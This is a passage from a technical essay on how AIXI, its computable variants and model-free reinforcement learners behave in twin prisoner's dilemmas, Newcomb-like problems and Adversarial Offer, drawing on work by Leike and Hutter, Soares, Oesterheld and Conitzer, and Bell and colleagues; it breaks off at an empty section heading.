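Suppose *g* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.2. Defecting forever is worth 10 points. Trying cooperation is worth 20 points if the other player is a mirror and 9 if it always defects. The weighted average is 11.2, so AIXI tries cooperation. If *w* is only 0.05, the average is 9.55, so AIXI defects. It learns nothing from defecting, so its calculation is the same in every later round, and both it and its copy defect for the rest of their lives.

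The threshold also shows how patient an AIXI trained in the laboratory would have to be. If describing the mirror takes *k* extra bits, *w*/(1 − *w*) is about 2⁻ᵏ, so the trial is worthwhile only when 1/(1 − *g*), roughly AIXI's effective horizon in rounds, exceeds 2ᵏ. For 20 extra bits, the horizon must exceed about a million rounds.

When a trial of cooperation is worth making, both copies make it in the same round, because they have the same program and the same history. Each therefore sees the other cooperate just as it cooperates itself. The "always defects" candidate gave this a probability of zero, so AIXI rules that candidate out. But candidates other than the mirror may still fit what AIXI has seen. One possibility is "the convert", an opponent that matches AIXI's first cooperative move and then cooperates forever, whatever AIXI does. Against a convert, AIXI could earn 3 points a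 round by going back to defection.

Here is what happens at *g* = 0.9 if the mirror starts with a weight of 0.2, the convert with 0.05, and the defector with 0.75:

| Round | Weight on defector, mirror, convert before the move | Both copies | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | Defect | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 4 and after | 0, 1, 0 | Cooperate | 2 |

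The defection in round 2 is another experiment. It loses the agent 1 point if the other player is a mirror, and gains it an extra point in every round if the other player is a convert. AIXI therefore defects when the ratio of the convert's weight to the mirror's is above 1 − *g*, which is the earlier inequality with different candidates. Both copies defect and get 1 point each, which rules out the convert. From then on, each copy cooperates because it treats its own move as the cause of the other's, although their moves actually match because they ran the same two experiments at the same times.

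AIXI's full list never shrinks to a single candidate, because there is always a longer program that has behaved like a mirror so far but will later stop. But the mirror's weight can't fall as long as the moves match, because the mirror gives every match a probability of one. Wyeth and Hutter point out that, whatever actions the agent takes, AIXI's mixture gives a run of perfect matches at least a fixed fraction *w* of the probability that their echoing environment gives it. Here *w* is the environment's starting weight, so the total surprise can't exceed log₂(1/*w*) bits. They also show that a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts lacks this guarantee.

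AIXI could also try cooperation because its opponent might be playing tit for tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's previous move and is also consistent with a run of mutual defection. Against tit for tat, starting to cooperate earns nothing in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 18 at *g* = 0.9, compared with 10 from defecting forever. So an AIXI that gives almost no weight to the mirror may still try cooperation if it gives enough weight to tit for tat.

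When both copies make this trial, each sees the other cooperate where strict tit for tat predicted one more defection, which rules out that hypothesis. A looser version, in which the opponent occasionally cooperates unprompted, survives. It may well keep more weight than the mirror hypothesis, and continuing to cooperate is also the best response to it. The copies could therefore settle into cooperation, each believing that the other is reciprocating. This would not happen in a single game, because there is no later round in which to be rewarded.

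The agent that Poland and Hutter describe, which can't consider the mirror, makes an odder mistake. It predicts the opponent's next move by counting what has followed each combination of moves, and it starts each count as if it had already seen one cooperation and one defection. If mutual defection has led to another defection eight times, it expects defection next time with probability 9/10. It has no data on what follows its own cooperation, so it expects defection there with probability 1/2. With the payoffs used here, trying cooperation loses 1 point now and raises its expected reward over the next two rounds by about 1.03, so a planner that looks that far ahead tries it.

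Its copy cooperates in the same round, but the learner's counts connect each move only with the moves of the round before, when both copies defected. The learner therefore records that cooperation followed a mutual defection and raises its estimate of that happening again from 1/10 to 2/11, which counts in favour of defecting.

All of this assumes that the copies always make the same move. If they have had different experiences before they meet, they may give different weights to the hypothesis that the other agent exactly mirrors their moves, and one may try cooperating while the other defects. The cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. This outcome is impossible with an exact mirror, so that hypothesis drops to zero weight for both agents. Hypotheses in which the other agent matches only most of the time keep some weight, but less than before.

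### The argument over what AIXI can learn about itself

In 2014, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued at length about whether AIXI could come to understand that it is part of the world. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, put the case against it as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Nate Soares, later one of the authors of *Functional Decision Theory*, was arguing along similar lines. (His Precommitment game is about an agent that must rewrite its own program, which is a different difficulty from recognising a copy.)

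Bensinger argues that if two physically identical AIXI-type agents met, neither could "draw direct inferences from its twin's computations to its own computations". AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, and AIXItl, a computable version with limits on running time and program length, is too big to be among its own. A person who sees what a drug does to other people can infer what it would do to him because he thinks of himself as one mind among many, which AIXI has no way to do.

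Xia replies that AIXI only lacks data. Engineers could attach a scanner that reads AIXI's transistors and sends the readings to AIXI as input, and AIXI would then model its own hardware like any other part of the world. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings. But it would still assume that its future actions will come from its own formula, whatever happens to the transistors.

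Some readers thought twins could get around this. One suggested giving two AIXI-type machines cameras, mirrors in which to watch their own arms move, and lights that come on when they get a reward, then putting them in a room together. Others objected that watching its twin's destruction wouldn't teach a machine about its own death, because its own percepts would continue. The first reader then proposed connecting several copies of AIXItl with cables so that each could read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, the simplest program that predicts a copy's own percepts and the others' might be one that computes them all in the same way.

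That seems plausible for percepts, and it answers the broad claim that AIXI can learn nothing about itself by observation. It helps less in the twin dilemma. Suppose a machine has learned enough from the cables to predict its twin's next move exactly. It still compares its own two actions against that prediction, and defecting scores higher whichever move it predicts. Knowing the twin better makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't make the twin's move depend on the machine's.

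One commenter reported discussing the problem with Hutter, who expected AIXI to form a self-model by watching itself act, much as a person sees his own hand while writing. On this account, AIXI would model all of its hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. That exception may not matter much for avoiding falling anvils, the usual example in the argument, but it matters a great deal in the twin dilemma because the missing part is exactly what AIXI shares with its copy.

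A participant who had long argued that AIXI can learn such facts eventually identified the same gap. A program can simulate AIXI's body in any level of detail, including the signals arriving at its inputs. But the simulation doesn't determine the output signal, because AIXI supplies that itself when it considers what to do.

There is a cleverer way to connect the two moves, which came up in a related argument about Newcomb's problem. A program can simulate a world in which the other player cooperates, and then get stuck in an endless loop if AIXI defects. A second program can do the reverse. AIXI's formula counts only programs that produce output, so the first adds to the value of cooperating and the second to the value of defecting. If each has weight *u* and independent opponents have the rest, the difference in value is

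$$2u-u-(1-2u)=3u-1$$

AIXI then cooperates when *u* is above 1/3. AIXI's move doesn't cause the other player's in either program, so the physics is unchanged. The extra instruction may add only a few bits.

The objection to this was that nothing AIXI observes would support the extra instruction. The program in which the other player cooperates fits if both players cooperate and fails if both defect, with or without the loop. The relative weight of the two versions therefore never changes, and the shorter one stays ahead. This is a good objection, though it assumes that the prior favours the shorter one by enough to matter. The defenders had shown that AIXI's list contains programs that would make it cooperate, but not that those programs would ever have enough weight to do so.

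Another complaint was that AIXI is a learner, so it is unfair to test it on a one-shot problem it has never seen. The critics answered that they meant a trained agent. The complaint is right about an untrained AIXI, whose move depends on arbitrary starting weights. But training doesn't necessarily help it cooperate, since training in ordinary physics favours programs that work out the other machine's move separately from AIXI's own. To help, training would have to include many rounds in which the copies' moves were hard to predict but still matched.

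The critics were right that AIXI can't represent the real reason its copy matches it, but it could still learn to expect the match, as the defenders argued. Neither side calculated how likely AIXI is to learn this, which depends on its prior.

### How much depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a short lemma about how freely one can choose this prior. A universal mixture is an average that gives positive weight to every environment on AIXI's list. Take any such mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any single environment ρ from the list, and combine them:

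$$\xi'=q\,\xi+q'\rho$$

If *q* is positive, *q'* is not negative, both are fractions, and their sum is at most 1, then ξ′ is also a universal mixture, so an agent that plans with ξ′ is as much an AIXI as one that plans with ξ.

Let ρ be the mirror version of the game, with *q'* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, and let rewards lie between 0 and 3. In AIXI's first game, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting under the mirror, which contributes 0.8 after weighting by 0.8. Under the rest of the mixture, defecting earns at most 3 points more, which contributes at most 0.6 after weighting by 0.2, so AIXI cooperates. If ρ is instead an opponent who always defects, AIXI defects by the same arithmetic.

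The change to the prior is small by the standards of the theory, since multiplying the old weights by 0.2 is equivalent to making every old program about 2.3 bits longer. For predicting a computable sequence, changing the universal computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant, so theorists can usually ignore the choice of computer. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour. In a one-shot game, a difference of two or three bits can reverse the agent's move.

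More rounds don't necessarily correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI following any computable policy. It assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once AIXI deviates. As long as AIXI conforms, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so its weight never falls. AIXI deviates only if it expects less than some small reward ε from the policy, since it then has little to lose.

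Two copies with a dogmatic prior for defection, and a small enough ε, defect forever. They get 1 point each a round, a third of the maximum, which is enough to keep them from trying anything else. Two copies with a dogmatic prior for cooperation get 2 points each a round. They cooperate without recognising each other, and would cooperate with any player as long as it earned them a reasonable reward. Against a player who always defects, they would get 0, so their expected reward could fall below ε and they might start defecting.

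Another construction, the indifference prior, makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The universal computer reads the first *m* bits of each program as a mask that flips some of AIXI's actions before they reach the rest of the program. Every mask has the same weight, so on average AIXI's actions make no difference to its percepts. Two such copies therefore choose their actions only by how they break ties. If they toss separate coins, all four outcomes of the game occur equally often.

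Leike and Hutter regard the computers behind both priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by weighting universal computers by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation doesn't converge. One could require that the chosen computer and some standard computer each need only a short program to simulate the other, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of computer.

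One explanation for the trouble in long games is a lack of exploration. A learner that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, so it relies on its prior and may never take the actions that would correct that prior. Copies that keep defecting because *w* is too small are an example. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a variant of AIXI with added exploration, does better. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whatever the prior.

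This guarantee covers matched copies of BayesExp, even though neither is computable, because a player whose copy always matches it receives exactly the percepts that the mirror environment would produce. The best policy in the mirror environment is to cooperate, so over time both copies would come to cooperate in nearly every round. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp explores excessively to achieve this guarantee, sometimes even when it expects to lose a lot of reward by exploring. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. If the copies play a single round, exploring has no value because they can't use what they learn later, so their initial weights determine the move.

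## Is such an agent exploited, or does it only miss the gains from cooperation?

Two copies that defect against each other get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating, and nobody profits from their loss. But if one copy cooperates while the other defects, the defector profits, getting 3 points while the cooperator gets 0. An outsider who can predict the agent may also be able to take its money.

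### Losses between copies

Copies with matched moves can't exploit each other, because neither can ever be a lone cooperator.

A copy gets 0 only when it cooperates and the other defects. Different random bits can make their actions differ from the first game. If each cooperates independently with probability 0.1, a given copy is the lone cooperator in 9% of games. Their actions can also differ because they have different histories or because engineers have installed a software update on only one machine.

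When one copy cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator is hurt, but the pair gets 3 points in total, compared with 2 from mutual defection. If each copy is equally likely to be the cooperator, each expects 1.5 points from such a mismatch. The harm lasts only if the same copy keeps cooperating, and a learner that gets 0 every round has good evidence that it should stop cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects gets either 1 or 3, whoever it plays. Even a perfect predictor cannot exploit it in this game, so an outsider who wants to profit from predicting it has to offer it a different one.

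### An outsider who predicts the agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a game, Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller has two boxes, and a buyer may buy one for $1 or buy neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25. The buyer pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average, losing an average of $0.25 per purchase, while an EDT agent buys nothing.

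A CDT agent buys a box. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would take the first or second box, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted it would take neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

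The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε), or between $2 and $2.50 at 60% accuracy. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can run a copy and be right every time, so the buyer loses the whole dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a version with a guaranteed loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that future choice like any other uncertain event, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

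The buyer would earn $0.50 on average by tossing a coin if the seller couldn't predict the toss, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks better. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin, in which case a CDT agent won't use one.

Other replies change the agent's decision theory. One requires the agent to make a *ratifiable* choice, meaning one that still looks best when the agent expects to make it. If the buyer can't flip a coin to decide, none of its options is ratifiable. When it expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and when it expects to buy nothing, both boxes look full. Another reply has the agent follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee, but the agent still loses money on average when it faces only the Tuesday offer.

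A more successful change is for the agent to consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so the agent buys nothing. But it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an implemented learner that plans in a similarly pessimistic way on small Newcomb-like problems.

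### Would a learner stop buying?

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* argues that AI systems which weigh their options by causal reasoning implicitly act like CDT agents. But the buyer in Adversarial Offer starts with a fixed belief that its choice can't affect the contents of the boxes, whereas AIXI learns the consequences of its actions from experience. Its candidate environments include one in which whichever box it buys is usually empty.

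Suppose AIXI faces the same offer repeatedly and cares only about the current purchase. At first, it gives nearly all its weight to candidates in which the contents don't depend on its choice. Together, these candidates predict that the box it picks is full with probability at least one half. If that box is full only a quarter of the time, they predict badly and lose weight to the candidate that gives the correct probability.

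How long this takes depends on the prior. If the correct candidate starts with a handicap of 20 bits, or odds of about one in a million, and the others give each box an even chance, the average results are roughly as follows:

| Seller's accuracy | Money in a full box | Loss per purchase | Purchases before AIXI stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 | $1.00 | 20 | $20 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $0.25 | 110 | $28 |
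| 60% | $2.20 | $0.12 | 680 | $80 |

The least accurate seller makes the most money in total, because her trick is the hardest to distinguish from bad luck. But all three sellers eventually lose their customer, because each disappointing purchase is evidence against the beliefs that led to it. Mutual defection, by contrast, can continue forever, because a defecting agent would see exactly the same result against a mirror as against an opponent who always defects.

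A learner that can't consider the right hypothesis never stops buying. Some box always looks worth buying if all its hypotheses predict the boxes from earlier rounds alone, which is how Poland and Hutter's agent predicts its opponent's moves. Even AIXI may have to learn again if the seller changes the game. Rock-paper-scissors for money has much the same structure, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played people about 2.2 million times and won 61% more often than it lost.

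Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that a learner with limited computing power can escape a simplified version of the offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise, so it pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

Their learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects to get, the learner has to keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of the promises. In the long run, the learner must also not expect more reward on average than it gets.

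One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. This hypothesis is always right, so the learner can reject it only finitely often and must eventually expect at least 1/2. The learner has to take the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds to meet that expectation on average. More generally, if the learner can easily identify an option that guarantees some reward, its long-run average is at least that reward. In Adversarial Offer, it can guarantee itself $0 by buying nothing, so its average loss shrinks to zero, though the theorem doesn't limit how much it loses first.

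### Two games that AIXItl can't win

In 2014, Nate Soares described two games in which training doesn't help. The player is AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, running on a computer inside the game's world.

The Precommitment game takes place on a simulated grid with two cells and lasts five steps. AIXItl controls a robot called Rob, which starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100, which Rob can't take by force. AIXItl's reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell at the end, provided Rob is there too.

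Omega is willing to trade. If Rob comes over and commits to dropping its $1 on the third step, Omega will drop its $100 on the same step. Rob can then pick up the $100 and carry it home. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl to find out what Rob will do, so it reads the first eight registers (memory slots) of Rob's computer. It trades only if they contain a simple standard program that will drop the $1 and then wait until the next step. Rob can keep any other program in the later registers and return to it after the wait.

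A short hand-written program wins this game. AIXItl never does, even if it plays repeatedly and remembers every game, because its actions control only the register that holds Rob's next command, and it runs the same program at every step. Soares says full AIXI would fail for the same reason in a world where it could run.

The second game, HeatingUp, has payoffs close to those of the twin dilemma, with Rob's payoff first:

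| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can find out how to exploit Omega only by doing a lot of computation, which heats its computer. Omega can measure the heat, and defects if and only if Rob gets hot. Rob should therefore cooperate without thinking too hard. But AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every action, including cooperating. It always gets hot, so Omega defects and AIXItl receives a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

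Soares agrees with the objection that AIXItl could win the Precommitment game if it sat outside the world and designed Rob's program, but replies that any agent we build will be inside the world. He also considers the objection that it is unfair for Omega to read Rob's code. He answers that the game doesn't single out AIXItl, since any agent able to rewrite its own registers could learn what Omega wants. He adds that HeatingUp causes the same kind of trouble without anyone reading code.

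The obvious fix is to let AIXItl's actions rewrite its program. Soares pointed out that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and that its successor might not even model its environment. One reader expected such an agent to replace itself with something useless before it had learned the rules. Another suggested a wrapper that runs whatever program AIXItl writes and then restores AIXItl from a backup. The wrapper seems workable in the Precommitment game, because Omega allows other programs in the later registers. Soares agreed that a useful variant was probably possible, but thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification.

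Neither game involves exploitation, because Omega also does worse when the deal fails. It loses the chance of $1 in the first game and gets 1 instead of 2 in the second. The cause differs from that in the twin dilemma. AIXItl could predict Omega perfectly and still fail, because the obstacle is its own hardware.

### A game where the copies need to differ

Identical behaviour is useful in the twin dilemma, but it can also be a handicap. Suppose two copies each choose left or right, and each gets 1 point if their moves differ and 0 if they match. Deterministic copies with the same input always get 0. Copies that toss a coin also get 0 if they share the result. If they toss independently and each goes left with probability *p*, each expects

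$$2p(1-p)$$

This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where each gets 0.5 on average.

A CDT agent that ignores the connection between the copies expects to do at least as well without a coin. If it believes the other goes left with probability *q*, it goes whichever way it thinks the other is less likely to go, expecting the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. The copy reasons the same way and makes the same move, so both get 0. An EDT agent that knows they are copies tosses the coin if it has one, because its decision to toss is evidence that the other is tossing too.

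AIXI could learn to use the coin. A run of zero rewards makes independent opponents less probable, and AIXI gives up little expected reward by trying the coin once left and right both appear worthless. But if left and right are the only moves and the copies break ties identically, they can learn that they always match but be unable to stop. They need something that differs between them. For example, if one copy sees that its room number is odd and the other sees that its number is even, the policy "odd goes left, even goes right" earns each of them 1 every time.

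The game has the same structure as Death in Damascus, a standard problem in which a traveller chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one he predicts the traveller will choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies a version in which Death knows only the probability that the traveller will choose each city. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Always choosing the same city earns 0, while choosing each half the time earns 5 on average, which is the best possible result. The paper shows that a common type of learner, which usually takes the action that has looked best so far but occasionally experiments, can't settle on this even mixture because it always favours one action.

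### The look-alike that defects

A learner that has come to cooperate with its copies can be exploited by a look-alike that defects. An AIXI that cooperates because it expects its opponent's moves to match its own is especially vulnerable, since it has no representation of the shared program that makes them match. If a different program that looks the same replaces the copy, AIXI continues to cooperate until lower payoffs lead it to stop.

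Suppose AIXI has two candidates left for its opponent, a mirror that matches its moves 99% of the time and a look-alike that always defects. The odds favour the mirror by 1,000 to 1. AIXI cares only about the current round, so it cooperates while the mirror's weight is above about 0.51. When it cooperates and the look-alike defects, the odds fall by a factor of 100, to 10 to 1. It cooperates again, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and it defects from then on. AIXI has scored 0 in two rounds where defecting would have earned it 1 each, and the look-alike has gained 6 points.

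A more careful look-alike would match AIXI's moves in most rounds and defect in only one round in a hundred. The imperfect mirror predicts this pattern, so AIXI would never detect the look-alike. But the look-alike gains only 1 extra point from each defection, so it scores little more than an honest copy would.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a lower bound on the long-run average payoff of their own learners, which can come to cooperate with each other. Each learner averages at least the amount it could guarantee with a fixed move, provided that its hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1, so even a persistent defector can't keep such a learner's long-run average at 0. The bound doesn't cover the first few rounds.

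It also doesn't help an agent that meets each partner only once and can't tell copies from look-alikes. Suppose some of its partners are exact copies and the rest are look-alikes that always defect. Cooperating again beats defecting only if more than half of the partners are copies. If nine in ten are copies, the agent averages 1.8 points by cooperating, and each look-alike gets 3. Those 3 points give others a reason to build more look-alikes. Once look-alikes make up half the population, the agent averages only 1 point by cooperating, the same as by always defecting.

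## What do trial-and-error learners do against their copies?

Many reinforcement learners choose actions based only on which rewards have followed which actions in the past. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner keeps only its policy, and makes an action more probable when good rewards follow it. Both kinds are called *model-free*. They have no list of candidate environments to reweight, so they can't represent the hypothesis that the other player is a copy, or any other hypothesis.

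That record takes many rounds to build up. Suppose for now that each learner cares only about the current round's reward and chooses its move without looking at earlier moves.

### Copies that always move together

Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, a learner that ignores later rounds changes its estimate *Q*(*a*) as follows:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

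If copies share their random bits, their moves match even when they experiment, so cooperating always earns a reward of 2 and defecting always earns 1. The learner keeps an estimate of each move's reward, and the learning rate α is a fraction that sets how far each new reward shifts that estimate. If α is 0.1 and both estimates start at 0, ten trials of each move bring them to about 1.3 for cooperating and 0.65 for defecting. With more trials they approach 2 and 1, so the learner cooperates.

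AIXI cooperates with its copy only if its prior gives enough weight to an environment that mirrors its moves. A Q-learner needs no such prior, but it must try both moves. A Q-learner that starts with estimates of 0, defects first and never experiments will defect forever, because its estimate for defection rises above 0 while its estimate for cooperation stays at 0.

Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor foresees the action itself and the player can't randomize unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which results depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, on Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma. In both, SARSA learned to take the action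 with the highest expected utility.

### Copies that only share a policy

Suppose the copies have the same policy and cooperate with probability *q*. A learner averages 2*q* points when it cooperates and 1 + 2*q* when it defects, so defecting averages one point more whatever the value of *q*. But the learner's average across both actions is 1 + *q*, which is highest when the copies always cooperate.

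To see where the two results come from, give the learner and its copy separate probabilities. The learner gets 2 points when its copy cooperates and 1 point when it defects itself, so its average reward is

$$V(q_{\text{own}},q_{\text{copy}})=1-q_{\text{own}}+2\,q_{\text{copy}}$$

The learner's reward changes at a rate of −1 as its own probability rises and +2 as its copy's rises. When one shared number sets both probabilities, the rates add up to +1.

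Standard policy-gradient learning measures only the −1. The method multiplies each reward by a factor that says how the policy would have to change to make the action just taken more probable. For this policy the factor is 1/*q* after cooperating and −1/(1 − *q*) after defecting. Averaged over many rounds, the learner's estimate of the slope is

$$q\cdot\frac{1}{q}\cdot 2q\;-\;(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{1-q}\cdot(1+2q)=-1$$

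The learner therefore lowers *q*. Its copy does the same, and their average rewards fall towards 1. If the copies had always made the same move, the average rewards in the formula would have been 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, instead of 2*q* and 1 + 2*q*. The estimate would then have been +1, and the same learning rule would have led both copies to cooperate.

The trouble arises because the copies explore independently. An ε-greedy Q-learner picks a move at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the move with the higher estimate. With ε at 0.1, it makes the move it doesn't prefer in one round out of twenty. Two copies that prefer the same move therefore match in most rounds, but when one tries the other move, its copy almost always doesn't. When both prefer to cooperate, a learner averages 2.9 from defecting and 1.9 from cooperating. When both prefer to defect, it averages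 1.1 from defecting and 0.1 from cooperating. In both cases, a learner that tries both moves finds that defection earns one point more on average.

### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues study the general form of this kind of situation, which they call a Newcomblike decision process: rewards and later states can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. Their starting example is a self-driving car that decides each day at random whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so the car finds that careful driving is only slightly slower. Once many such cars drive carefully and people know it, drivers start cutting them off, and careful driving becomes much slower than the experiment suggested.

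In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. Taking one box pays 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty. Dividing these rewards by five gives the twin prisoner's dilemma between copies with matched policies, so anything they prove about one game also holds for the other.

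Their central theorem rests on two assumptions about the learner. First, it eventually chooses the action with the highest estimated value almost all the time. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Q-learning and SARSA meet the second assumption if they keep trying every action, their learning rates are suitable, and small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the results. Under these assumptions, if the learner's policy converges, the limit must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes with positive probability is a best action for an agent with that policy. The proof is that if a better action existed, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would move away from the limit.

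In the twin dilemma, certain defection is the only ratifiable policy, because defection pays one point more at every *q*. It is also the worst policy for two copies to share. More generally, in a symmetric game between agents with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both to follow it. Learning can fail even in games without a temptation to defect. Suppose two copies get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B and choosing A a third of the time, so the theorem allows the copies to settle on B and get 1 each instead of 2.

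A learner that stops exploring can converge to more policies, because its estimates for actions it no longer takes need not be accurate. It can converge to any policy that always takes the same action, including always cooperating. For example, two Q-learners that never explore and start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting will cooperate forever.

Some learners, like the ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus, never settle, but a *softmax* learner can settle on a mixture of actions. It gives every action some probability, with more for actions of higher estimated value, and a "temperature" parameter controls how strong this preference is. Bell and colleagues tested one on an uneven version of the problem, in which two copies each get 10 if their choices differ, 5 if both choose Aleppo and 0 if both choose Damascus. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one,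 chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature at different speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each speed. The learner reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't guarantee convergence. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges on one specially built problem with three actions. They suspect the same is true of a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the learner's own policy and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their experiments with an ε-greedy learner, its favourite move kept changing, and each favourite lasted longer than the one before. They have not proved that this continues forever.

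Failing to converge isn't always bad for the learner. In this rock-paper-scissors game, the ratifiable policy mixes the three moves evenly and loses 3 points a round on average. In the experiment, the learner and its opponent each chose the learner's favourite move 99% of the time, so nearly every round was a draw and the learner lost only about 0.09 points a round.

The same could happen in the twin dilemma. Bell and colleagues also prove that if a learner's exploration dies away and its long-run action frequencies converge, any actions it keeps taking in a positive share of rounds must earn the same reward when always taken. Always cooperating earns a reward of 2 and always defecting earns 1, so the learner must end up making one of these moves in nearly every round. Their conditions don't rule out that this move is cooperation.

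### What has worked well in the past

In apparent contrast, Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that simple learning leads to EDT, which tells an agent to cooperate with an exact copy. Nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so experience can't directly test the hypotheticals of rival decision theories. But a learner can still repeat the choices that high rewards have followed in similar problems, which psychologists call the law of effect. Those are the choices that would be the best news, and EDT recommends such choices, so the learner ends up following EDT. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but useful for understanding what simple learners do in such problems.

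Bell and colleagues, who include Oesterheld, explain how the two results fit together. The learner in Oesterheld's setting, and in earlier work by Albert and Heiner, assigns a value to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy. Bell and colleagues' learner chooses a policy but assigns values to actions. This difference has no effect under matched moves, where the learner's action determines the copy's, but it matters under matched policies, where the copy's behaviour depends on *q* and not on which action the learner draws.

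A learner that evaluates policies might cooperate with probability 0.2 for a hundred rounds, average about 1.2 points, then switch to 0.8 and average about 1.8. It would conclude that cooperating more often is better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict a policy's reward from the policy itself, but say it isn't yet clear how practical these are.

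But this only works if both copies change *q* at the same time. If one copy tests 0.8 while the other stays at 0.2, the first copy's average falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Copies that choose trial policies independently have the same problem as copies that choose trial moves independently.

Even a learner that values only actions can pick up a link between its policy and its copy's if its record covers periods with different policies. Suppose both copies cooperated with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half. The average rewards are then:

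| Rounds | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at 0.9** | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| **Both at 0.1** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **All rounds together** | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Defection scored a point higher than cooperation within each half, but cooperation scored higher overall because most cooperative moves came from the half in which the copy was also cooperating. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A learner that keeps one running average for each action would have only the figures in the last row, so it would cooperate.

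### Experiments with identical Q-learners

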